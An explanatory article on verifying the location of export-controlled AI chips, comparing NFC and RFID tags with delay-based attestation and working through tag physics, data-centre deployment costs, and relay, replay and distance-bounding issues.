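# NFC and RFID location tags for AI chips, compared with verification built into the chip

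## What a chip's location claim must prove, and the case against short-range tags

Location verification for AI chips means checking where a chip is after its sale. Governments that restrict exports of these chips, which run large AI systems, want proof that the chips stay where a licence allows. One method is to attach small radio tags to the hardware and read them with equipment at each data centre. The tags would use near-field communication (NFC) or radio-frequency identification (RFID), the techniques behind contactless payment and electronic passports. The other method uses a secret key inside the chip, which lets a distant computer confirm which chip is answering. The time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be.

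In 2024 Brass and Aarne compared the available methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They preferred chip-based verification and dismissed NFC and RFID unless there is both a universal agreement to use such systems and a more secure way of checking the equipment alongside the chips.

### Export controls and diversion

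AI chips perform the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. The leading ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. GPUs were originally made for 3D video games, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The US restricts exports of these chips to keep its lead and because advanced AI has military uses. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI.

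The United States imposed its first sweeping restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them to catch chips designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The ban is no longer total, as the Department of Commerce now licenses Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not its best, case by case. It approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are largely exempt.

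Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that the authorities did not approve. It is hard to prevent because of how chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes: customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, or from resellers supplied by distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they know that it intends to divert the chips.

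Grunewald outlined the usual smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of GPUs or 10,000.

Nobody knows precisely how many controlled GPUs are smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate of about 100,000 for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. Reuters reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. The smugglers allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Jensen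 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening.

Knowing a chip's location is not enough to tell whether its owner complies with the law. Until recently, a GPU could legally be in the Malaysian region of Johor while a customer in Shenzhen used it over the internet. The November rule closes much of that gap by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that supplies computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify. Tags and response-time measurements can at most help verify location.

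### What a verifier may want to know

The verifier is whoever checks the evidence. It could be the chipmaker, an independent auditor or a regulator such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces the controls. "Where is the chip?" covers several questions, some much harder than others.

For export control, the verifier may only need to know that a chip is outside a forbidden country, not the chip's address. The precision required depends on how close the chip is to that country. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, whereas Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China.

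Confirming that a chip is at its declared site requires more than confirming its country. The verifier needs a record of which chip belongs where, usually a central chip registry, and a measurement precise enough to tell one site from another. A positive result also confirms the country. Locating a chip with no prior claim to test is harder still. Regulators might want to do this to find large undeclared clusters, but an error of more than several kilometres would make the result impractical for that purpose.

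A verifier can look for signs that a chip has moved since installation by comparing its response times with earlier ones. If the response time suddenly grows or shrinks, somebody may have moved the chip. A change in the data centre's internet connection can have the same effect, so the change justifies an inquiry and not much more. A chip that stops reporting, or reports an implausible position such as the middle of the Pacific, also deserves a closer look.

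These answers are useful only if they come from the right device. Attestation provides signed evidence of a device's identity and state that can be checked remotely. In a simple version, the maker places a unique secret key in the device. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the device returns it with a signature that only this key can produce, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's records. A printed serial number offers no such protection because anyone who reads it can copy it. This form of attestation works only if the key stays secret, and it proves only the device's identity. A genuine chip gives an equally valid signature in Tokyo and in Shanghai, so the verifier needs further evidence to link the signature to a location.

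### Who would try to cheat

How strong that evidence must be depends on who holds the chip. IAPS adopts three classes of adversary from CNAS, which uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

- **Minimally adversarial** owners spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. American technology companies are the example in the IAPS report. Basic security is enough for them, since the threat of punishment does most of the work.
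- **Covertly adversarial** owners will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. International shell companies belong here, and so do firms with suspicious ties to rival governments. Against them the verifier needs exceptionally secure hardware or software.
- **Openly adversarial** owners spend very heavily and do not mind if others find out. These are rogue states and their intelligence agencies, and the corresponding standard is provable security.

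Most chip smuggling, as Grunewald describes it, is covert, so a method that works only on owners who fear being caught misses the main problem. But a shell company that vanishes after one delivery falls somewhere between covert and open, because it wants secrecy until the chips are gone and has little to lose afterwards.

Such an owner can block the location report or falsify it. If the owner blocks it, the verifier can notice the missing report and investigate. Falsifying it, called spoofing, is worse because the verifier receives a report that looks normal.

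### Three families of location method

IAPS sorts the existing methods by where the location information comes from.

| Family | How it works | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-reported | A receiver calculates its own position from outside signals, as with GPS, and reports it | About 3 m to 100 m | False signals are cheap to make, and buildings block the real ones |
| Topology-based | The device reports which cell towers, wifi routers or radio beacons are in range, or the verifier looks up its internet address | About 50 m to 500 m | It depends on insecure public infrastructure |
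| Delay-based | Servers at known places time the device's authenticated replies | About 10 km to 1,000 km | Positions are coarse, and the method needs a network of trusted servers |

The precise location methods, such as satellite positioning, are the easy ones to fool. Ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them, and researchers have built a working attack for about $200. In another demonstration, a team from the University of Texas at Austin steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments showing any sign of trouble. Attestation does not solve this problem, because even a chip with a perfectly protected key would sign a position that was already false.

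Satellite signals are weak, and the walls, metal and radio interference in a data centre tend to drown them out. A roof antenna would restore reception, but it would give its own position rather than that of the chip it is cabled to. Receivers that resist spoofing typically need several antennas or a gyroscope, and an AI chip has little room for them. Encrypted satellite signals are mostly reserved for armed forces, and an attacker may still be able to fool a receiver by recording a signal and playing it back.

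A determined owner can also defeat topology-based methods. One researcher fooled such a system with less than $120 of equipment. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that anyone can disguise an internet address with a virtual private network or a proxy.

Delay-based verification locates a chip only approximately, but it relies on a physical limit. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 km in a millisecond, so a quick reply proves that the chip is not far away. Private fibre lines and deliberate delays can distort the estimate, and IAPS concedes that the method will not always defeat covert or open adversaries. Brass and Aarne nonetheless recommend this family of methods. Nvidia has since built location software on this principle, which customers can choose to use, and Congress is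 considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory.

### The argument against NFC and RFID

Brass and Aarne dispose of short-range tags in a single paragraph. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. NFC and RFID work only over short distances, from about 1 cm to about 100 m.
2. Additional components, which a footnote identifies as beacons or base stations, must therefore stand next to the chip.
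3. Somebody must install these components in the data centres in advance.
4. Without an existing agreement to use such systems universally, and without methods for more secure attestation of the components, the technology does not appear useful for verifying AI chips.

Brass and Aarne offer no experiment, cost estimate or worked attack for any of these. That matters little for the first three, which concern familiar engineering, but the conclusion depends on the fourth, which they assert without giving a reason. They describe both of its conditions as necessary, so meeting only one would not make the tags adequate. They do not claim that meeting both would be sufficient.

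The third premise gives little support on its own, because delay-based checks, the favoured alternative, also need equipment in advance. IAPS estimates that several dozen servers at most would cover the world for these checks, whereas tags would need readers or beacons in every participating data centre. The argument gives no reason why the agreement must be universal, but one follows from this requirement. If only some sites have the equipment, the verifier cannot tell a smuggled chip from a lawful chip at a non-participating site, since neither produces a reading.

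Elsewhere in the same report, Brass and Aarne give a reason for the attestation condition. They warn that Chinese agents could reach timing servers placed inside China, tamper with them and make them return false measurements. A tag reader in the chip owner's own building is always within the owner's reach, so if the worry is sound for a guarded server, it is at least as sound for a small radio device in a rack.

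It is less clear which system the paragraph describes. It appears in the discussion of asset-reported methods, next to GPS, yet the paper's summary lists radio beacons as topology-based. The chip could detect a fixed beacon, or a fixed reader could query a tag on the chip, and an attacker would have different parts to forge in each design. The attestation condition covers only the beacons or base stations. If the design uses a tag, the verifier must also know that the tag is still on the right chip, a requirement the paragraph does not mention.

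Later writers have added little. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions to govern advanced AI and calls delay-based verification harder to spoof than asset-reported GPS or RFID tracking. He makes the comparison in one sentence and doesn't test it. He also cites Brass's work for location verification, so his view is hardly independent confirmation. He puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but light in fibre travels less than a couple of kilometres in that time. The true figure would be in the tens of milliseconds.

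Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways to verify a chip's location, from document checks and inspections to delay measurements, and tags are not among them. They point out that delay-based verification starts only when a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. Neither Brass and Aarne nor Belfield considers whether a tag might help at that stage, when the chip is boxed and unpowered.

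## How NFC and RFID work, and why their range calls for equipment at each site

Most tags are passive, with a small chip and an antenna but no battery. They take their power from the reader's radio field, so they can answer while the AI chip they label is boxed and switched off. The field weakens quickly with distance, so the reader must be within a few centimetres or a few metres, depending on the frequency. Active tags have a battery and reach further. IAPS gives a range of 1 cm to 100 m for NFC and RFID, which covers all of these types, but they need very different amounts of equipment.

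### NFC and the magnetic near field

NFC operates at 13.56 MHz, in the high-frequency (HF) band. The reader sends an alternating current through a coil, which creates an alternating magnetic field. When the tag's coil enters this field, the field induces a current in it, as in a transformer, and that current powers the tag. The tag replies by connecting and disconnecting an electrical load across its coil. Each change in load slightly alters the current in the reader's coil, and the reader decodes these alterations as data.

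This process, inductive coupling, works in the near field, where most of the energy stays around the antenna instead of travelling away as radio waves. For a small antenna, the near field extends to a distance of roughly the wavelength divided by 2π. The wavelength at 13.56 MHz is about 22 m, so the near field extends about 3.5 m.

The practical range is much shorter because the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance. On the axis of a circular coil with radius a, the field at distance d is proportional to

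a² / (a² + d²)^(3/2)

For a coil with a radius of 5 cm, the magnetic field at 10 cm is about 9% of its value at the centre of the coil. At 50 cm it is about 0.1%. The power that a tag can draw depends on the square of the field, so at 50 cm it is about a millionth of what it would be at the centre. A stronger transmitter adds little range, since doubling the range takes about 64 times the power.

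Ordinary NFC readers therefore work within about 10 cm, and often within 4 cm. A larger coil reaches further because its field stays strong out to roughly its own radius. Tags built to the ISO/IEC 15693 standard also need only a tenth of the field that a contactless payment card does, which gives them a maximum range of about 1 m. *ICODE DNA NFC Forum Type 5 Tag with AES Cryptography*, from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, lists one of the longest figures, a gate width of up to 1.5 m. If the gate has an antenna on each side, the tag is never more than 75 cm from one of them.

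Metal reduces these distances. The reader's field induces currents in a nearby metal surface, and those currents create a second field that opposes the first. A tag on a metal server case may receive almost no power unless a spacer or a layer of magnetic material separates the two.

### UHF tags and the link budget

Passive tags for tracking stock and equipment mostly use ultra-high frequency (UHF), at 902–928 MHz in North America and 865–868 MHz in Europe. The wavelength is about 33 cm, so a tag several metres away is outside the near field. The tag's antenna collects part of the energy from the radio wave the reader transmits. The tag replies by changing how strongly it reflects the wave, a technique called backscatter.

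Engineers estimate the range with a link budget, which compares the power that arrives at the tag with the power that the tag needs. In free space, with no obstacles or reflections, the power that arrives is

P × G × (λ / 4πd)²

Here P is the reader's effective radiated power, G is the gain of the tag's antenna, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. The example below uses these inputs:

- **Radiated power: 4 W.** The American rules in eCFR's *Operation within the bands 902-928 MHz, 2400-2483.5 MHz, and 5725-5850 MHz* allow a transmitter of 1 W if it hops among at least 50 frequencies. They also allow an antenna that concentrates the signal about fourfold (6 dBi) without any cut in power.
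- **Wavelength: 0.328 m**, which corresponds to 915 MHz.
- **Power needed by the tag: 10 microwatts.** Datasheets write this as −20 dBm, meaning 20 decibels below one milliwatt. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.
- **Tag antenna gain: 1.** This assumes an antenna that favours no direction.

The maximum distance is 0.0261 × √(4 / 0.00001), or about 16.5 m. A simple dipole antenna facing the reader collects about 1.6 times as much power, which extends the range to about 21 m.

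Manufacturers' figures fit this calculation. NXP's *UCODE® DNA*, a UHF tag chip, has a listed read sensitivity of −19 dBm. With a gain of 1, the formula gives a range of 14.7 m, and WIoT Group's *UCODE® DNA* advertises "up to 15 meters" for the same chip. The advertised range is therefore close to the calculated range with nothing in the way. Newer chips need less power. Impinj lists −25.5 dBm for its M800 series, which would raise the calculated range to about 31 m.

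The reflected signal also has to be strong enough for the reader to detect. If the tag in the example reflects a third of the power it receives at 16.5 m, about 30 trillionths of a watt return to the reader. A good reader can detect this, so the power reaching the tag usually limits the range more than the reader's sensitivity does.

### Reading tags among metal racks

In a server room, metal close to a UHF tag shifts the frequency at which the tag's antenna works best, and metal further away reflects the reader's signal. Where the direct and reflected waves cancel each other out, they create a null, a small spot in which the tag gets too little power.

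Arora, Mallinson and colleagues (2007), in *The Practical Feasibility of Using RFID in a Metal Environment*, mapped these effects with a robot. They fixed a UHF tag designed for metal to the middle of a 30 cm square metal sheet, and the robot moved the reader's antennas through 3,780 points at distances of 5 to 95 cm. The reader detected the tag at about 15% of the points with brass behind it, 43% with aluminium, 77% with mild steel 1 mm thick and 45% with steel 1.5 mm thick. Even the readable region contained nulls, and the researchers could not predict their positions.

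Arora and colleagues attribute the differences at longer range to the conductivity of the metals. This explanation is doubtful, because they give brass a conductivity close to that of copper, but ordinary brass conducts less well than aluminium. The measurements still show that a tag's range on one surface is a poor guide to its range on another.

Mounting the tag on a 5 mm plastic spacer raised the readable share on steel from about 78% to 91.6%, and a 10 mm spacer raised it to 94.7%. Tilting the tag by about five degrees also reduced the number of nulls. A server's outer surface may have room for a spacer, but the area around a GPU is crowded with heat sinks and other components.

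Products for server rooms have correspondingly short ranges. *Data Center & Server Room Solutions*, a catalogue from the seller atlasRFIDstore, includes a tag with a range of up to 2.5 m on metal. In free space, a tag would receive about 44 times as much power at 2.5 m as at 16.5 m. The small antenna and an older chip probably account for part of the gap, and the metal for the rest.

Trials in working data centres show that UHF tags can perform well when carefully chosen and placed. ODIN Technologies, an American company that installs RFID systems, tested seven types of metal-mount tag in 2008, partly in a data centre with more than 500 devices. It could inventory a rack of 40 servers in less than 30 seconds (RFID Journal, 2008). ODIN's president rated data centres 8 out of 10 for difficulty, mainly because the tagged metal stands so close to other metal. He said that some users had read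 rates of 100% while others struggled (RFID Journal, *RFID Benchmark Tests Prove Positive for IT Asset Tracking*, 2008). ODIN had a commercial interest in a favourable result.

In a test closer to the problem of tagging an AI chip, ODIN attached tags to memory modules inside servers and swept a handheld reader over them. Only two of the seven tag types were small enough, and one of those failed on modules without a metal heat sink. The better tag worked when the server was open, but ODIN got no readings after closing the metal case.

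A tag on the GPU is much harder to read than a tag on the outside of the server. But the external tag identifies only the server case, so the verifier needs another way to confirm that the original GPUs are still inside.

*Distributed Inference and Query Processing for RFID Tracking and Monitoring* (2011) describes a laboratory experiment using a model warehouse with 20 tagged cases, each containing five tagged items. The average read rate was 85% in the normal arrangement and 70% after the researchers put a metal bar on each shelf. At 70%, a single pass over 1,250 tags would miss about 375. If every attempt were independent, about three tags would still be unread after five passes.

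Repeated readings are unlikely to be independent in a data centre, where neither the tag nor the reader moves. A tag in a null will fail again on the next attempt. Arora and colleagues found that nulls seem to shift when the reader changes its power, so a fixed reader could vary its power and use more than one antenna. Failed readings matter more for verification than for ordinary stock-keeping because a lawful chip whose tag can't be read looks the same as a smuggled one.

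None of these trials involved racks of modern GPU servers. The 2008 benchmark and the warehouse experiment show what can go wrong, but we cannot infer a read rate for today's AI data centres from them.

### Battery-powered tags

An active tag generates its own radio signal, so the reader does not have to power it from a distance. Ranges of about 100 m are common, and some systems reach several hundred metres in the open. A few readers could cover a large room.

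The longer range makes the reading less precise. A signal that fills the building is little help to an operator who wants to know which rack holds a server. According to ServerWatch's *RF Code Tracks to the Rack*, RF Code, a maker of active tags, found that its first company-wide tracking system did not suit data centres for this reason. SecurityInformed reports that Intel's programme manager avoided larger passive tags because a reader aimed at one rack would also pick up tags from racks further away. But an error of 100 m hardly matters for export control, where knowing the country may be enough.

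Active tags have batteries, which add maintenance. HARTING's *How RFID Shifts Data Center Asset Tracking Into High Gear* (2019), a vendor's guide, recommends passive tags for data centres because active ones add heat and weight and need replacing more often. However, RF Code's active tags are designed to last five to seven years, the same as the equipment they label. Active and passive tags differ more clearly in cost. In 2011, active tags started at about $50, while even passive tags for metal surfaces cost no more than about $5.

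A battery does not remove the need for equipment at the site either, because a receiver must still be within range of the tag. When Cisco tested active tags at its offices in India, the project team concluded that it would first have to upgrade the wireless network there.

### Fixed numbers and cryptographic answers

The simplest tags return a fixed number. In UHF systems this is often a 96-bit code that identifies the manufacturer, the type of product and the individual item. A factory can lock the number so that nobody can change it on that tag, but it is still easy to copy onto another device.

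A cryptographic tag also contains a secret key, which it uses to answer a fresh random number, or challenge, much as a chip does in attestation. An attacker cannot reuse a recorded answer because the next challenge will be different. Cheap UHF tags typically use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric method in which the tag and the verifier hold the same secret key.

This calculation takes little power. According to NXP, the UCODE DNA chip needs −19 dBm to return its identifier and −18 dBm to perform AES authentication. In the link budget, the extra power needed for authentication reduces the range by about 11%, from 14.7 m to 13.1 m. Writing new data takes more power and would work only to about 6 m. NXP's 13.56 MHz tag also performs AES without a battery. Cryptographic tags do not necessarily need special readers, since NXP's *UCODE Guard* describes an AES tag that works with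 standard UHF equipment.

With a shared key, whoever checks the tag's answer needs the secret, and anyone who steals it can imitate the tag. Public-key signatures avoid this because the verifier needs only a public key, but they require more computation. Some electronic passports produce such signatures using power from an NFC reader, which can supply several milliwatts at close range. A UHF reader could deliver about 2.7 milliwatts to a tag 1 m away in free space, 270 times the 10 microwatts in the earlier example. At distances found inside a rack, power alone does not seem to rule out public-key signatures.

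A passive tag has no power between readings, so it cannot keep a clock running, receive satellite signals, contact the verifier or record a journey. Its answer also doesn't include its position. The verifier has to infer the tag's location from the reader's, but an attacker may be able to relay the messages from a tag somewhere else.

### Three ways to arrange the equipment

In the first arrangement, each chip or server carries a tag, and fixed readers in the data centre query the tags at regular intervals and send the responses to the verifier. A manufacturer could attach the tags at the factory. Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced in 2008 that it would preinstall UHF tags on two server lines, according to RFID Journal. The readers are harder to deploy because somebody must install them at every site where the chips may lawfully go.

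In the second arrangement, a beacon at the site transmits a signal, and a receiver in the server or chip detects it. The server then reports which beacon it detected over its ordinary network connection. Many servers can use the same beacon, so a room might need only a few beacons. However, each server needs a receiver, and IAPS notes that methods of this kind typically require at least an antenna on the chip. An antenna inside a closed metal case would have the same difficulty as ODIN's memory tags. Putting the antenna on the outside of the server seems more practical, but then the server would detect the beacon, not the GPU. The server must also be running, whereas a passive tag can be read even when the server has no power.

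In the third arrangement, the chips carry tags and an inspector brings a reader. The inspector knows where the building is and needs no permanent equipment there. The tags must be in place before the visit, but they arrive with the hardware.

IAPS's premise that the components must be in the data centre in advance therefore holds for the first two arrangements, which let a distant verifier check chips every hour or every day. It does not hold for inspections, but these show only that the chips were present during the visit, and an owner could move them the following week.

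Inspections with a handheld reader could be fairly quick if the tags are on the outside of the servers. An inspector who spends one minute at each rack would finish a site with 313 racks in a little over five hours. If the tags are on the GPUs and the inspector has to open 1,250 servers for ten minutes each, the work would take about 208 hours.

Sampling would shorten the inspection. If 5% of the servers no longer contained their registered GPUs, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such server about 95% of the time. Opening 60 servers would take ten hours. The owner would have to accept the interruption, and the inspector would have to choose the sample from a complete registry without telling the owner in advance which servers were chosen.

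### An example with 10,000 GPUs

The amount of equipment needed for continuous checks depends on where the tags are. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server and four servers to a rack, has 1,250 servers and 313 racks, the last one half full.

Two older HP projects suggest how to connect the antennas. In 2004 HP described a prototype server cabinet with one 13.56 MHz reader and 14 antennas on the door, which read the tags on the servers inside. RFID Journal's *Meijer Tests HP's IT Asset-Tracking RFID System* (2006) reports that the product never reached the market. A newer HP system, then on trial at an American grocery chain, could identify the exact slot each server occupied. HP's project manager compared the metal rack to a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, and would not say how the system got around the blocking.

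The model for UHF is a test data centre in Munich that the German company T-Systems ran with Intel. RFID Journal's *T-Systems, Intel Test RFID to Track Servers at Model Data Center* (2012) describes how the operators tracked 150 servers in eight racks. Each rack had one antenna, and each four-port reader served four racks. A switch on the rack door triggered a new inventory whenever someone opened or closed the door. The operators identified which rack each server was in but did not try to locate the server within the rack.

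The table applies these layouts to the larger site. For tags on the servers, it assumes one HF antenna per server or one UHF antenna per rack. For tags on the GPUs, it assumes that the antennas must be inside the metal case, with one HF antenna beside each GPU or one UHF antenna for all eight. No trial on GPU servers has confirmed the assumptions for tags on the GPUs.

| Technology | Position of the tag | Antennas | Readers | Assumed connection |
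|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| NFC or other HF | Outside of the server | 1,250 | 313 | One reader per rack |
| NFC or other HF | On the GPU | 10,000 | 1,250 | One reader per server |
| UHF | Outside of the server | 313 | 79 | One reader per four racks |
| UHF | On the GPU | 1,250 | 313 | One reader per rack |

Denser racks would reduce some of these numbers. With 72 GPUs to a rack, as in Nvidia's NVL72 systems, the UHF design for server tags would need 139 antennas and 35 readers. However, one antenna might not reliably reach every tag in a rack that dense.

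In the main example, the smallest tag system needs 79 readers for one data centre, while delay-based checks need at most several dozen landmark servers worldwide. IAPS estimates that a software-based delay system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Assuming a UHF reader with its antennas costs $1,500, the 79 readers would cost about $120,000. Readers for nine similar sites would cost more than $1 million, excluding installation.

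The cost is still small compared with the price of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, the data centre's chips cost $300 million, and the readers would add about 0.04%. HP hoped to keep the cost of its system to a few percent of the price of a rack, according to InformationWeek's *HP Tries To Corral Those Pesky Servers*. Racks of AI chips cost far more than racks did then, so the percentage should now be lower. Cost is therefore a weak objection to tags on the outside of servers. Fitting antennas inside servers is harder because server makers would have to change their designs.

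Each reader needs electricity and a network connection, and each antenna needs a cable. Electricity is the easiest of these to supply. If a reader uses 15 W, all 79 together use about 1.2 kW, while 10,000 GPUs at 700 W each use 7 MW. The network connection is harder to arrange. If the readers send their data through the owner's network, the owner can interrupt it. A separate mobile or fixed line adds cost and may conflict with the site's security rules.

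Reader failures also leave gaps in the verifier's records. If a UHF reader that serves four racks fails, the verifier loses track of 128 GPUs. An HF reader for one rack covers only 32, but the site needs about four times as many readers, and any of them could fail. If 2% of readers fail each year, the site would have one or two failures a year with 79 readers and about 25 with 1,250. Each time, the verifier would have to determine whether the reader had broken or somebody had disconnected it.

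Tag readers have to be within a few metres of the chips, which in practice means inside the premises of the company under inspection. Someone acting for the verifier therefore needs access to the building to install the readers and to examine them after a fault. A landmark server does not require this access, since it can be in a facility that the verifier chooses.

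## What a tag reading proves about identity, proximity and location

Suppose a working reader in a data centre reports a valid answer from a tag. The verifier can conclude that a particular AI chip is in a particular building only if five separate claims are true, and each can be true while the next is false.

| Claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. A genuine tag answered | The answer is a recording from last month |
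| 2. The tag answered just now | The tag is abroad, and radio equipment forwards its messages |
| 3. The tag was close to the reader | The owner has moved the reader and the tag together |
| 4. The reader was at its declared place | The owner has taken the tag off the chip and left it beside the reader |
| 5. The tag was on the declared chip | Nothing, if the other four claims also hold |

Cryptography and precise timing can establish which tag responded, that its response is not a replay, and that it is near the reader. The messages between tag and reader are the same wherever the reader is and whatever the tag is attached to, so these methods cannot establish either fact.

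### Fresh challenges and recorded answers

A cryptographic tag proves its identity by using its secret key to answer a random number, called a nonce, from the verifier. The nonce also shows that the answer is fresh, because a recorded answer works only if the verifier sends the same number again. Longer numbers make a repeat less likely. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, describe payment cards that receive 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 4.3 billion. An attacker with a million recorded answers would have the right one for about one challenge in 4,300. With 128-bit numbers, that falls to about one in 3 × 10³².

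This protection fails if the attacker can predict the nonces. For example, if the reader in the owner's building chose them, the owner could learn next month's nonces, collect the tag's responses and replay those responses after shipping the server away. The verifier should therefore generate each nonce itself and send it only when requesting a response.

### Relays

An attacker can also forward a live answer instead of replaying an old one. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the idea to a puzzle that Conway described in 1976, in which a little girl has to defeat a grandmaster at correspondence chess. If she plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other, she cannot lose both games, even if she barely knows the rules.

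In a relay attack on a tag, one device near the reader and another near the tag forward messages between them. The real tag receives the reader's challenge and calculates the right answer. The reader then reports that the tag is present, though it may be thousands of kilometres away. A longer key or a better cipher does not prevent this, because the attacker never has to break the encryption.

*Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2009) observes that the vast majority of RFID authentication protocols assume that the tag is near, because its radio range is short. This is a poor assumption, since researchers have built working relays against RFID tags, NFC devices and keyless cars. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* reports that relay devices for cars were already on sale online, and *Association-based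 Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) still lists payment cards, car keys and RFID access systems among the possible targets.

Relays are a more serious problem for chip verification than for shop payments, where the victim is usually a cardholder who doesn't know the relay is happening. In a data centre, the attacker would be the owner of the chips, who controls the equipment at both ends and can rent a fast line between them.

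### How far away a late answer can be

A relay always adds delay. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each extra nanosecond in a round trip allows the tag to be up to 15 cm further away. A verifier can use the round-trip time to calculate the tag's maximum distance, but only if the tag's response time is known.

The usual standard for contactless cards, ISO/IEC 14443, already limits how long a reader waits for an answer. *nfc timing restrictions* (2011) gives a range of 302 microseconds to 4,949 milliseconds for this frame waiting time, which agrees with the standard's formula of 4,096 cycles of the 13.56 MHz carrier, doubled up to 14 times. A tag that answered instantly could be about 45 km away and still meet the shortest limit, or 742,000 km away and still meet the longest.

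The waiting time limit lets a reader give up on a card that has stopped responding. The card helps set the limit and can ask for more time, which a relay could use to forward messages. An answer within the ordinary waiting time is therefore not evidence of proximity.

A shorter time limit does not work if the tag has to do cryptography before it answers. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) gives several milliseconds as an example of how long a simple tag might need. If a tag normally needs 4 milliseconds and an attacker can make it run 10% faster, that saves 0.4 milliseconds, which is enough for the signal to travel an extra 60 km each way without the reply arriving late.

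Radu and colleagues measured how much reply times vary. They placed payment cards at five angles and six distances, from 5 mm to about 31 mm, and timed each arrangement 20 times. One was a test card with Mastercard's relay protection, in which the reader times an exchange of nonces. The table converts the gap between the fastest and slowest replies into distance.

| Exchange | Gap between fastest and slowest | Equivalent distance |
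|---|---:|---:|
| Low-level anti-collision reply, all three cards | 2.36 µs | 354 m |
| Low-level selection reply, ordinary Mastercard and Visa cards | 209 µs | 31 km |
| Payment-level nonce exchange, test card | 20–29 ms | 3,000–4,300 km |

The payment-level replies were slower when the card was further from the reader, likely because the card received less power and calculated more slowly. The signal's travel time had almost no effect, since moving a card by 26 mm adds less than 0.2 nanoseconds to the round trip. When Radu and colleagues relayed the test card's exchange, the times for three of ten attempts were within the range they had measured without a relay.

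In an export control case, a relay between Johor and Shenzhen, which are about 2,600 km apart, would add at least 26 milliseconds over a direct fibre line. The payment-level check could easily miss that delay because its normal timing varies by about as much. A low-level check would catch it, even with the 209-microsecond variation of the ordinary cards.

The low-level check does not need an accurate estimate of the card's processing time. The test card's selection exchange took 1,124 microseconds on average. If the verifier treated all of that as travel time, the card could be at most 168 km away. That limit would rule out a relay from Shenzhen to Johor, but not one from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, which are about 100 km apart.

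### A timing check in the card standard

Radu and colleagues proposed moving the timed exchange to the low level, where replies are more regular. The reader times an exchange of two random numbers with the card. *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments* explains that the card later signs these numbers as part of the payment, so a device near the reader cannot substitute its own numbers.

ISO, the international standards body, is adding a mechanism of this kind to ISO/IEC 14443. The final draft amendment, *Cards and security devices for personal identification* (2026), calls it a timed nonce exchange. The project began in March 2023, and the draft needed two rounds of voting before ISO registered it for final approval in April 2026. The final vote ran from 10 June to 5 August. ISO is drafting the matching test methods separately.

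The mechanism could serve any application that uses these cards, and *ISO/IEC Standardisation work* lists access control, transport tickets and identity documents as well as payments. It would not cover the longer-range 13.56 MHz tags built to ISO/IEC 15693, or the UHF tags that are most practical for servers, which would need a separate standard. A verifier could use it with an antenna beside each GPU, but that is the most expensive of the layouts considered earlier.

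### Distance bounding

A distance-bounding protocol removes cryptographic calculations from the part of the exchange that the reader times. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, introduced the method. The reader sends one random bit, the tag immediately returns one bit, and the reader measures the round trip. They repeat this n times. If t is the measured time, t_p the tag's processing time and c the speed of light, the distance d satisfies

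d ≤ c × (t − t_p) / 2

For example, a round trip of 120 nanoseconds, with 20 nanoseconds allowed for processing, puts the tag within 15 m. If the tag can answer in 5 nanoseconds, it could be about 2.2 m farther away than that, so the verifier must use the shortest processing time the tag could achieve, not its average.

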